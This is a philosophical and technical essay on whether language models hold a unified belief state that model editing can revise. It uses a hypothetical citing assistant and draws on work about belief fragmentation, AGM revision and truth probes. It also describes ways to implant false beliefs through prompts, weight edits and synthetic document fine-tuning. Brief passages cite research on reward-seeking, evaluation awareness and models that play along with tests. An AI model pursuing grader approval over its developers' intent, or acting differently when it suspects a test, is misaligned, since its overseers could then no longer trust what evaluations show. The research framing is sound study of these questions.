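# Whether language models have a unified belief state that an edit could revise

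## Editing a belief to test a desire

Model editing means changing a trained model so that it treats a chosen claim as true. Engineers began using it to correct errors and outdated facts without the expense of retraining. AI safety researchers also use it to try to learn what a model wants for its own sake, by changing what the model believes and watching what it does next. This method assumes that the model has one belief on the matter, which the edit either revises or fails to revise.

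Suppose an assistant adds citations to every answer. It may want citations for their own sake, or it may add them because it believes that users check them. Its ordinary behavior doesn't show which is true, since both explanations predict that it will add citations. Researchers therefore teach the model that users never see citations because the software removes them before displaying the answer, but the assistant continues to add them.

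The assistant may keep citing sources after the edit because it has a final desire for citations, meaning it wants them in its answers whether or not anyone reads them. Or the edit may have failed to change the belief, so the assistant still cites for the benefit of users who, as far as it can tell, are checking. A third possibility is that the edit worked in some contexts but not others. In that case, the model might tell a researcher that citations never reach users, yet answer a user's question about tax law as if the user will follow up every source.

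Such a partial update makes it hard to tell a final desire from a failed edit. Researchers commonly check an edit by asking the model about the claim. Here the model passes, so they rule out a failed edit and conclude that the assistant has a final desire for citations, although it may have been citing for its users all along. Finding a context where the old belief survives doesn't rule out a final desire, because an assistant with one could also have updated only partially. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports edited models that show a belief in one scenario and lack it in another. An Alignment Forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, goes further and argues that language models have no crisp beliefs to check, only a collection of belief-like tendencies.

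### Weights, activations and context

A model's weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The program splits incoming text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the weights and the results for that token and the ones before it. The program uses the final activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

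Context means all the text that a model has received or written before a given answer. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any attached documents, and the model's own earlier replies and reasoning. Two conversations with the same model use the same weights but may have very few activations in common. Information in the weights about users and citations can affect an answer only through the activations that a particular context produces. The model's design doesn't guarantee that a question about the interface and a request for tax advice will draw on the same stored information.

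Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The writers of that text disagree with one another, and the model predicts better if it can continue each writer's text as that writer would. Developers then train the model as an assistant, using examples of good replies and reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person or a program) scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some add a stage between these two. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) take a pre-trained model and train it on generated documents that discuss how its developer wants it to behave, then give it the usual alignment training.

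The citing habit could have come from reinforcement learning if graders liked sourced answers. The scores would not show why the model cites, because a grader that rewards citations gives the same reward to a model that wants citations and to one that wants to be useful to people who check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar problem. A model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

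### Final and derived desires

Philosophers distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it because it leads to something else one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) calls these intrinsic and instrumental desires; they are also called final and derived desires. A derived desire depends on a means-end belief, the belief that doing one thing brings about another. Someone can have both kinds of desire for the same thing. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. An assistant might likewise want citations for their own sake and want them more because users check them.

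According to a common version of the most widely held theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Actions therefore result from a desire and a belief together, and more than one combination of the two can explain the same action. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may eat them for her health, and an AI system that learns her goals from the choice alone cannot tell which.

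Belief is no more secure a starting point than desire, since researchers infer both from behaviour. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. They make no claim about feelings or consciousness in using the word this way.

Researchers can solve this by changing one member of the pair while holding the other fixed. According to the encyclopedia, a rational being that wants an end, and concludes that some step would make the end more likely, comes to want the step as well. The new desire is stronger when the original desire is stronger and when the step seems more useful. So if researchers cut this means-end link by removing the belief that the step is useful, a desire for the step that depended wholly on that belief should disappear too.

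A little arithmetic shows what the test needs. Let *f* be the value that the assistant places on citing as such, and *g* the value it places on a user's checking a citation. Let *c* be its credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, that a user will check, and let *k* be the cost of adding the citation. The assistant cites when

f + c × g > k.

Researchers intend the edit to reduce *c* to 0. If citing then stops, *f* was too small to sustain it alone. If citing continues, either *f* exceeds *k* or enough of *c* has survived to make up the difference. An assistant with no final desire at all (*f* = 0) that values a checked citation at ten times *k* will keep citing at any credence above 0.1, so making the model doubtful is not enough to stop it. The inequality also contains only one *c*, but the model's credence may differ between tasks. If it is 0.02 when the model describes the interface and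 0.9 when it drafts an answer, the researchers have measured only the first number, although the second governs the citing.

For the test to work, the edit must change only the belief in question, and the model must act on the new claim as if it were true, not just recall it. Højmark and colleagues set these requirements in using the same logic to study what models believe about their graders. Researchers must also have identified the right link between citing and the end it serves. Citing might serve some other end, such as keeping the assistant's own claims accurate, in which case the assistant would keep citing even after it came to believe the new claim about users. Or the assistant might want to be rigorous and regard citing as part of being rigorous. The encyclopedia calls this kind of desire to cite a realizer desire. Citing would then be an instance of rigour rather than a means to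 it, so there would be no causal link for the edit to remove.

Philosophers also dispute whether a derived desire can outlive the belief it depends on. Cox (2020) discusses the thesis, which he credits chiefly to Michael Smith, that a derived desire consists at least partly of the desires and means-end beliefs that explain it. On that view, the desire cannot remain once the belief is gone. If derived desires are separate states, they can remain, at least for a time. For example, an employee who writes a weekly summary for a manager may still feel that it needs doing some weeks after hearing that the manager has left. Smith and Harcourt (2004), in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, treat instrumental rationality as a demand for coherence between final desires and means-end beliefs. An agent can fail to meet that demand, and nobody has shown that language models always meet it.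 If a derived desire lingered, the assistant would keep citing sources even after a complete update to the belief, despite having no final desire for citations.

Changing the world instead of the belief leaves the same ambiguity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a grid world in which a model-driven agent must pick up a key to open a door that blocks the way to its goal. In another version there is no door, so the key is useless, but it still influenced the agent's behaviour. Either an attraction to keys or a failure to register that nothing was locked would explain this.

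### Three ways to edit a belief

The simplest method leaves the weights alone and states the claim in the prompt. A system prompt might say that users of this service do not see citations, and the activations for all later text can draw on that sentence. Slocum and colleagues had another model write twenty system prompts for each false fact, all as convincing as it could make them, and kept the one that worked best. The edit lasts only while the sentence remains in the context. The model can also see where the claim came from, and the Alignment Forum post warns that models sometimes take a flat statement of an implausible fact as an instruction to role-play. Højmark and colleagues avoid the method for related reasons. A model may disbelieve an odd claim that it reads, or recognise the claim as part of a test and do what it thinks the testers want. For example, an assistant that reads that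 nobody sees its citations might keep including them because it suspects that its diligence is being tested.

A second family of methods overwrites an association at the place in the weights where the model appears to store it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, take the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle and run the model on it three times. They run it normally, then with random noise added to the tokens that name the Space Needle, so that the model tends to lose the answer, and then with the noise still there but one activation restored to its clean value. Where restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation matters for recalling the fact. The search leads them to certain modules in the middle layers, which they treat as lookup tables: a matrix of weights W turns a key, standing for the subject, into a value, carrying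 what the model has stored about it. They compute a new value that makes the model answer "Paris" and alter W so that the Space Needle's key retrieves it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the change in a simplified form. With k₁ for the key and v₁ for the new value, the editor adds to W the matrix

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁),

and multiplying the altered matrix by k₁ then gives exactly v₁. Of the later methods, MEMIT spreads thousands of such changes over several layers, while AlphaEdit confines each change to directions that leave a sample of other stored facts undisturbed. These methods work on claims with a subject, a relation and an object. "The Space Needle is in Paris" fits the mould; a story about software that strips out citations does not, and an editor has to break it into single-sentence pieces, as Slocum and colleagues did with their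 longer facts. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, object that such an edit reaches the model without a source, supporting evidence or any surrounding conversation, all of which help people to decide what to make of a new claim.

Synthetic document fine-tuning supplies that background in bulk by training a model further on many generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true. Researchers begin with a universe description, several paragraphs about a world in which the claim holds, with reasons and consequences. For the citing assistant, the description might explain when and why the company began to strip out citations, and how its support staff answer customers who ask for sources. A language model extracts the key facts and plans documents around them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes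 an example with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 33,000 ideas, each used for between one and ten documents. The model under study then trains on the finished texts by predicting the next token, much as it did in pre-training, although it has often already been trained as an assistant.

Højmark and colleagues write documents that describe what graders and other authorities prefer but never how models respond, because a model could simply imitate the response. For the same reason, the citation documents should say that users see no citations but should not describe an assistant that has stopped giving them. The training setup can also affect where an implanted belief shows up. Slocum and colleagues put a marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep the model from mentioning the claim in unrelated answers.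 Højmark and colleagues leave out both because they want the claim to come up during other tasks.

Sutradhar and Roger combine training on documents with prompting. They train one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a labelled slot in the prompt. After training, a researcher can write a new fact in the slot, which is meant to make the model treat that fact as something it already knew rather than role-play believing it.

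None of these methods settles in which contexts the model will use the new claim. Hase and colleagues ask whether a language model has a single set of beliefs or expresses the beliefs of different agents depending on context, and whose beliefs an edit would then update. This raises two questions for the citing assistant and any similar experiment. Does the model have a unified belief state, one set of beliefs that guides it in every context, so that "the belief was not updated" is definitely true or definitely false? And if an edit takes hold only in some contexts, can cutting the link between citations and the users who check them still show whether the assistant wants citations for their own sake?

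## What it would take for beliefs to form a single state

Let p be the proposition that the software shows citations to users, and let b(p) be the assistant's credence in it. If the assistant has a unified belief state, one function b gives the credence behind all its answers and actions. If the credence depends on the context, a single function cannot describe it, and b_c(p) stands for the credence that guides the assistant in context c. (The citing inequality used c for a credence. From here on c is a context, and if every user who can see a citation checks it, the assistant cites when f + b_c(p) × g > k.)

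Unity requires b_c(p) to stay the same across framing differences, which are differences between contexts that give no evidence about p. Suppose p is the claim that users can see citations, and b_c(p) is 0.02 when a researcher asks whether p is true and 0.9 when a user asks about tax. Neither message contains information about the software, so the assistant's beliefs are not unified. The exact wording of p matters. A tax question is some evidence that this user will check the sources, since a mistake could be expensive, but it is no evidence about what the software displays.

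A change caused by evidence is no breach. Suppose the credence is 0.02 in every context, and a user then complains that the second link in the last answer is dead. If users can see citations, perhaps 5% of conversations contain such a complaint. If they can't, perhaps 0.05% do, because a few people come across the raw text some other way. By Bayes' theorem the new credence should be

0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.67.

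The credence is now more than thirty times as high, but the same function b gives both values. In general, let e_c be the evidence about p in context c. The system is unified when a single b satisfies b_c(p) = b(p | e_c) in every context.

This definition depends on what counts as evidence. If a defender of unity could say that the assistant takes a tax question as a sign that the software displays citations, then any gap could be explained as a response to evidence. Researchers can prevent this by deciding before an experiment which features of a context bear on p. They also need to decide how large a gap matters. If the assistant's threshold for citing is 0.1, the difference between 0.02 and 0.05 would not affect whether it cites, but the difference between 0.02 and 0.9 would.

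### Four properties that can come apart

Sameness across contexts is easy to confuse with three other properties. A system's beliefs are consistent if everything it believes across all contexts could be true together. They are closed under logical consequence if, in each context, the system also believes whatever follows from what it believes there. *Consistency of Belief* (1971) defines these two properties separately and reports that philosophers have traditionally expected both of a rational person. Beliefs have a common cause if one internal state causes the relevant answers and actions in every context, so that changing this state changes them all.

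A simple program can have any one of the four without the others. Suppose it has one module for answering questions about the software and another for drafting replies to users, and each reads its own file. The first file contains the sentences "the software removes citations" and "if the software removes citations, users never see them", and the second is empty. The program's beliefs are consistent because nothing in them conflicts. But neither module has inferred that users never see citations, only one has any beliefs on the subject, and they share no internal state.

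Closure, sameness and a common cause can each exist without the other two. Closure exists alone if each module has a perfect reasoner, but one module's file states that the software removes citations and the other's states that it displays them. Each module then believes everything that follows from its own file, and the two contradict each other. Sameness exists alone if the modules have no reasoners and each file has its own copy of the same faulty text: the two sentences above, plus "users see the citations". The modules agree on everything, but their shared beliefs are inconsistent, and neither module has drawn the conclusion that the first two sentences imply. A common cause exists alone if both modules read a single entry, "citations removed: yes", but a programming error makes the second module read yes as no. Changing the entry changes both modules' behaviour, though they always disagree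 and neither draws any conclusions.

A program might store two copies of the same file and read a different copy in each of two contexts. While the copies match, its answers agree, so a researcher who tests it in both contexts will conclude that it has a single belief. If the researcher then edits one copy, the program will have two conflicting beliefs. Agreement across contexts before an edit does not guarantee agreement afterwards unless the answers share an internal cause.

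### Revising a single state

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of revision for all-or-nothing beliefs in 1985. They represent an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences closed under logical consequence, and define three ways to change it. Expansion adds a sentence p and everything that then follows, even if p conflicts with K. Contraction gives up p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from what remains. Revision adds p while keeping the set consistent. One can revise K by contracting it by not-p and then expanding the result by p.

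The AGM postulates constrain the result of revising a belief set K by a sentence p. Success requires the revised set to contain p. Consistency requires it to be free of contradiction, unless p is itself contradictory. Inclusion allows it to contain only beliefs that expanding K by p would also produce. Preservation requires every old belief to stay if p does not conflict with K.

Suppose the assistant believes that the software shows citations, that some users check them, and that nobody can check a citation that the software doesn't show. It then learns that the software shows no citations. Success requires it to add the new claim to its belief set, and Consistency requires it to drop the belief that the software shows citations. It must also drop one of the other two beliefs, because together they imply that the software shows citations. The postulates permit it to conclude either that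 no users check citations or that people can check citations that the software doesn't show, perhaps in a log. If it concludes the latter, it has fully accepted the new claim and still has a reason to cite for the users' benefit. A revision that satisfies the postulates can therefore preserve the means-end link that the researchers meant to remove.

Inclusion and Preservation don't constrain the revision in this example. Expanding a set by something that contradicts it yields every sentence in the language, so Inclusion rules nothing out, and Preservation doesn't apply to conflicts. They matter when the news is compatible with what the assistant already believes, for instance that the company has launched a phone app. The assistant must then keep all its old beliefs and add only what follows from them together with the news. Researchers who test language models against the postulates therefore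 need both claims that contradict the model's beliefs and claims that are compatible with them.

The standard rule for updating credences is conditioning. When an agent learns E, and nothing stronger, it replaces its credence in p with its old credence in p given E. The dead-link calculation followed this rule. David Lewis's *Why conditionalize?* (1999) defends it with the diachronic Dutch book argument. According to this argument, someone who plans to update in any other way will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

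Suppose Ann thinks rain tonight is 50% likely, and that if it rains the match is 60% likely to be off. But she plans to lower that 60% to 50% if she sees rain. She pays a bookmaker 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and the match is off, with a refund if the night is dry. She pays another 5 cents for a bet that pays 10 cents if it rains. Both prices are fair by her own probabilities. If it rains, she is willing to sell the first bet back for 50 cents, so she loses 10 cents on it and gains 5 on the second. If it stays dry, she gets her refund on the first bet and loses 5 cents on the second, so she is down 5 cents either way.

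An agent would lose far more if its credences differed between framings. If its credence in a proposition were 0.9 in one context and 0.02 in another, it would pay 90 cents for a dollar bet on the proposition in the first and sell the bet for 2 cents in the second, losing 88 cents. Neither theory of revision describes such an agent, since each starts with a single state, K or b, and specifies how that state should change.

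### Beliefs in fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis (1982) gives himself as an example of such an agent. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that they were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he never held all three at once, because his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment had the street running east–west, another had the railway running north–south, and both had the street and railway running parallel.

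Lewis counts something as true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. By this standard he held each of the three beliefs but not their conjunction, which no fragment contained. He also allows a stricter standard, which requires a proposition to be true according to every fragment. By that standard, he held only one of the three beliefs, that the street and the railway were parallel.

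Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that letting a single state contain the contradiction would predict the wrong behaviour. It is hard to say how someone who thought that Princeton had an impossible geometry would act, but the person in the example doesn't give up or set off at random. On the street he points north in line with one consistent map, and on the train he follows another. Dropping the demand for consistency therefore doesn't help, because the problem is using one state to explain all of his behaviour.

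Stalnaker (1984), in *Inquiry*, allows a person to be in several belief states at once, and holds that someone believes p if any one of these states entails p. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains that he used this idea to account in part for why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If the premises of an argument are in different states, there may be no single state that entails the conclusion, so the person may not believe it.

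A list of belief fragments doesn't specify which fragment guides behavior in which situation. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both believe that the culprit has a beard and also believe that he doesn't, so listing these beliefs doesn't distinguish the two witnesses. Calling them uncertain would also be wrong, since neither hesitates. Averaging the citing assistant's two values, 0.02 and 0.9, fails in the same way, because the mean of 0.46 describes the assistant in neither context and implies that it would cite in both.

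Elga and Rayo therefore represent a state of mind by an access table, which pairs each kind of choice with the information the person can use to make it. Their character Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears the name, but cannot give the name when he hears the number. The table lists the information in the row for the first task and leaves the row for the second blank. In Rayo and Elga's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each kind of choice has its own credence function, which makes the table a version of b_c(p). The rational action for each kind of choice is the one with the highest expected utility according to that row's credences. So an agent can act rationally on each occasion and still have no single set of beliefs.

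Indexing fragments by situation may not be enough. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice while playing his own game. One fragment guides his moves while another guides his advice. Similarly, an assistant might write a reply that contains three citations and also explains that citations never reach the user. To describe this case, c would have to include what the assistant is doing as well as the preceding text.

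Fragmentation also complicates revision, since new information may reach some fragments and not others. In another of Egan's examples, a storm cuts the power while a man is watching a film on television, so he decides to check his email instead and goes upstairs to turn on the computer. He has learned that the power is out, and he knows that computers need electricity, but the new information hasn't reached the fragment that guides his plan to check email.

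If every fragment conditioned on all the evidence, differences between them would tend to disappear. For example, if the two credences of 0.02 and 0.9 both responded to the dead-link complaint, they would rise to 0.67 and 0.999, and a second, independent complaint would raise the lower one to 0.995. Egan points out that uniform updating would also leave unexplained how anyone's beliefs become fragmented at all. A full description of a fragment therefore has to include which evidence it responds to, as well as its contents and the behaviour it guides.

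An edit to a fragmented system could thus work in several ways. It might change the credence within a fragment. It might change which fragment guides replies on a topic, so that replies about tax draw on information that used to guide only talk about the software, even though no fragment's contents have changed. Or it might cause fragments to merge. When Lewis noticed his mistake, he came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest, a direction that neither fragment had given to either of them. If the new claim enters only one fragment, the edit succeeds by the "at least one" standard and fails by the "every" standard, so "the belief was not updated" may be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

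Egan argues that fragmentation may benefit an agent with unreliable ways of forming beliefs, because it keeps mistaken beliefs from corrupting the others or misdirecting much of the agent's behaviour. By this argument, a model that confines an implausible implanted claim to a few contexts might be handling it more sensibly than one that accepts it everywhere, though it would be a worse subject for the researchers' test.

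### Whether fragments explain too much

A theorist who can add fragments at will can explain any behaviour after the fact. If an assistant cites sources in replies about tax, divorce and diabetes but not wills, the theorist can assign it a credence of 0.9 for the first three subjects and 0.02 for wills. If it had cited sources about wills but not diabetes, the theorist would only need to swap two numbers. This account redescribes the behaviour in terms of belief and doesn't predict whether the assistant will cite sources about pensions. Egan grants the point and adds that there should be some pattern of behaviour that would make it wrong to attribute beliefs and desires to an agent at all.

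Elga and Rayo reply that the rows of an access table must be fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, yet coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Jack's table meets both conditions because one row covers every case in which he hears a name and has to give an apartment number. Elga and Rayo reject other philosophers' requirement that fragments match real divisions in how the mind stores information, because they want to be able to say that two creatures have the same information even if their minds work quite differently.

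Their reply shows that a fragmented account can explain something, but it doesn't show how many rows are too many, which Egan regards as an open and urgent question. A unified state is an access table with one row, and each extra row gives the theorist another number to adjust. Researchers can make the question more tractable by defining the contexts in advance, estimating b_c(p) from some of the assistant's behaviour, and testing whether the estimates predict the rest. For example, a row for legal and financial advice is worth having if a credence estimated from replies about divorce also predicts what the assistant does about wills and pensions, but not if it predicts only the replies used to estimate it.

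Even a well-chosen set of fragments may leave out a good deal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who has the information needed to see that their own move allows an easy checkmate, but fails to use it. He finds fragmentation a more promising explanation than the suggestion that the player takes some impossible situation to be possible, but still calls fragmentation a crude simplification.

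### Standards for beliefs in language models

Theorists have mostly had to infer fragments from behaviour when studying people, but with language models they can also examine the internals. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, because researchers can read and alter every activation, and because the usual ways of eliciting honest credences, such as offering bets, fail with a system that cannot be paid. They also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, but this reason has weakened now that models carry out long tasks as agents.

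A common tool is the truth probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that what a probe finds should count as a belief only if it meets four conditions, each to a reasonable degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to know the truth. This condition is too weak by itself, because other properties correlate with truth in any set of test sentences. The two philosophers had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. The probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

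Coherence requires the representation to follow logic or the rules of probability, to cover compound sentences as well as simple ones, and to give the same result when a sentence is reworded. Uniformity requires the same way of reading the activations to work on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. For example, if researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should become less likely to choose an umbrella when asked what to carry in the rain.

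Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply the four conditions to a range of models. They find high accuracy in large models and moderate coherence. Pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changes behaviour, and probes trained on varied data find directions that generalise across subjects.

A model could meet all four conditions without having a unified belief state. One direction in its activations might mark truth on every subject, and the model might always use it, yet the activations could still mark "the software shows citations" as false in a conversation about the software and as true in a conversation about tax. Herrmann and Levinstein define coherence across sentences, not across conversations, and leave open how a model's beliefs should cohere over time. Conversely, a model might use a different code for truth on each subject but have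 the same credence in a given claim in every context. It would fail uniformity, and Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

Whether a model's beliefs are coherent is a separate question from whether they ought to be. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because no norm of rationality applies to it. On the paper's account, such norms apply to a system if it has states for which truth is the standard of correctness. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef.

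Hofweber and colleagues argue that after pre-training alone, a model's internal states serve only to help predict text, and a false representation may do that better than a true one. On their view, such a model may represent the world, but it has no beliefs, and there is no reason to demand coherence from it, since it learned from text full of contradictions. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for its states, and norms of coherence then apply. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human graders reward what the graders believe to be true, so the connection to truth may be looser than the argument needs. They also warn that contradictions in a trained assistant are hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to be coherent or may have succeeded in learning from incoherent text.

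To measure how strongly a model believes p, they look at how it would answer the question "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability of all the replies that assent, and ds(p) the total for those that dissent. The credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 0.06, "no" and its equivalents 0.54, and evasive replies the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.54), or 0.1.

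Credences measured this way might break the rules of probability, and the philosopher James Joyce's accuracy argument gives a reason they shouldn't. Each credence gets a penalty equal to its squared distance from the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. A model with a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p has a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether p is true or false. With 0.5 in each, its total would be 0.50 either way. A system that aims at truth therefore has a reason to give up the incoherent pair before it knows whether p is true.

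Hofweber and colleagues do not think that norms of updating apply to language models yet. They find it unclear what would count as a model's evidence, and they regard an edit as a change imposed from outside, not as the model's response to reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein are more willing to say that a model temporarily updates its beliefs on what it reads in a prompt. The definition of unity doesn't depend on which view is right. Even if a model has no obligation to condition on a user's complaint, b(p | e_c) still describes how a unified system would respond to it.

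Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent after an edit, however the edit came about. But they measure credence by asking a direct question, which is only one kind of context. For the citing assistant, this measure would give 0.02 for the claim that the software shows citations and could give 0.98 for its negation. Those two numbers are coherent, but the assistant could still be drafting its replies to users with a credence of 0.9 in the claim.

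## Whether beliefs belong to the weights, the conversation or the character

The citing assistant's credence is 0.02 when a researcher asks about the software and 0.9 when a user asks about tax. This shows disunity only if one believer holds both credences. If one colleague says that the office closes at five and another says six, neither has contradictory beliefs. Lewis's fragments about Nassau Street raised no doubt about who the believer was, because they all belonged to Lewis.

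Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained on many people's writing has no beliefs as a whole, and that only the individual agents it simulates in a given context have beliefs. He illustrates this with an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them without author labels.

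Of the articles the trained network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier could predict the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type. The network had learned to track an author within each article and write accordingly, but it had no set of beliefs about the toy world that stayed the same across articles.

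Chance can determine which author a model simulates. Andreas imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and happens to sample "sentient" as the next word. To continue plausibly, it then has to predict what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would say.

Real models are less consistent than the toy network. GPT-3, an early large model, wrote two statements that no coherent author would believe together: that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and that she always made it for them when they were a child.

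Because a model may only simulate agents, Hase and colleagues ask whose beliefs an edit updates. They suggest that an edit may fail to spread because different texts lead the model to simulate different agents. If the network were trained further on A-type encyclopedia articles that contain a new proposition, it might learn only that A-type authors believe it. Similarly, documents about the citing software might teach a model what the company's engineers believe without changing how it answers a question about tax.

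Hofweber and colleagues think, however, that training for truthful and consistent answers can give a model beliefs of its own. Nobody knows how far current training achieves this. When an edit fails to change a model's related answers, the editing method may be at fault, or the model may be poor at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may still be modelling the people who wrote its training text and have no single set of beliefs to keep consistent.

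### Four possible believers

There are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, according to *The Artificial Self* (2026), and four of them matter here. The believer might be the weights, which all of a model's conversations share. It might be an instance, which is the weights together with one particular context. It might be a persona, a character with stable traits, wherever that character appears. Or it might be a persona within one instance, so that the same character in two conversations counts as two believers. The choice determines which contradictions have a single believer behind them:

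| Contradiction between | Weights | Instance | Persona across instances | Persona within an instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two remarks by the assistant in one conversation | One believer | One believer | One believer | One believer |
| The assistant's remarks in two conversations | One believer | Two | One believer | Two |
| The assistant and another character in one conversation | One believer | One believer | Two | Two |

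Researchers usually test an edit in separate conversations, asking the model about the claim in one and giving it an ordinary task in another. The citing assistant's credences of 0.02 and 0.9 are therefore evidence against a unified belief state if the believer is the weights or a persona that spans conversations. If each believer exists only within one conversation, the two credences belong to different believers, and each believer may have a unified belief state.

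### The weights

One argument for attributing beliefs to the weights is that they retain what the model learned in training from one conversation to the next. Training for truthfulness and editing both change the weights. If beliefs belong to the weights, an edit is an attempt to revise a single belief state, and the revision is incomplete if the model still relies on the old claim in any context.

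David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we do not talk to the model in this sense. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise his reasons: a model is an abstract function that could exist without anyone running it, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so widely between contexts that no coherent description fits it.

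If a model is a function defined by its weights, then editing the weights replaces one model with another rather than revising a model's beliefs. A defender of belief revision could answer that the believer is the system that developers train and run, which survives a change of weights as a person survives learning something. The variation in behaviour is a more serious objection. If a model's credences depend on which character it is playing, they are hard to describe with a single function b, and using a separate function for each character brings back the worry about adding fragments at will.

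### The conversation

Hardware would be a more concrete candidate for what holds the beliefs than an abstract function, but hardware and conversations don't match one to one. A service may process one turn in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. The usual proposal is therefore that beliefs belong to a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever machines.

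Chalmers looks for something that really processes the inputs and outputs, persists through the conversation, appears to have coherent beliefs and desires, does have them, and forms a single system. He calls these states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they belong to a genuine mind. He settles on the thread, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. A thread continues even if the service switches to a different model halfway through.

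Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights persist through a conversation, and that these are too little to make a single mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this overlooks what passes between tokens inside the model. Components called attention heads let each token draw on activations stored for earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly large open model, 8 heads in each of 80 layers connect the prediction at token 101 to each of the 100 earlier tokens, for a total of 64,000 links.

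Some of these links carry plans. Researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyme. They found activations representing "rabbit" before Claude began the second line, and Claude ended the line with that word. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models has two minds in succession, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Moving the same model to another server is less disruptive, because the model rebuilds almost the same activations from the transcript.

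This dispute affects what an edit revises. Editing usually happens between conversations, when there is no instance whose belief could change. On the instance view, an edit determines what later instances initially believe, and answers from before and after the edit come from different believers. If a company swapped in the edited weights during a conversation, Chalmers's thread would survive and its beliefs might change. Beckmann and Butlin would have to treat the edited model as a new believer or explain why a small change to the weights differs from a switch of models.

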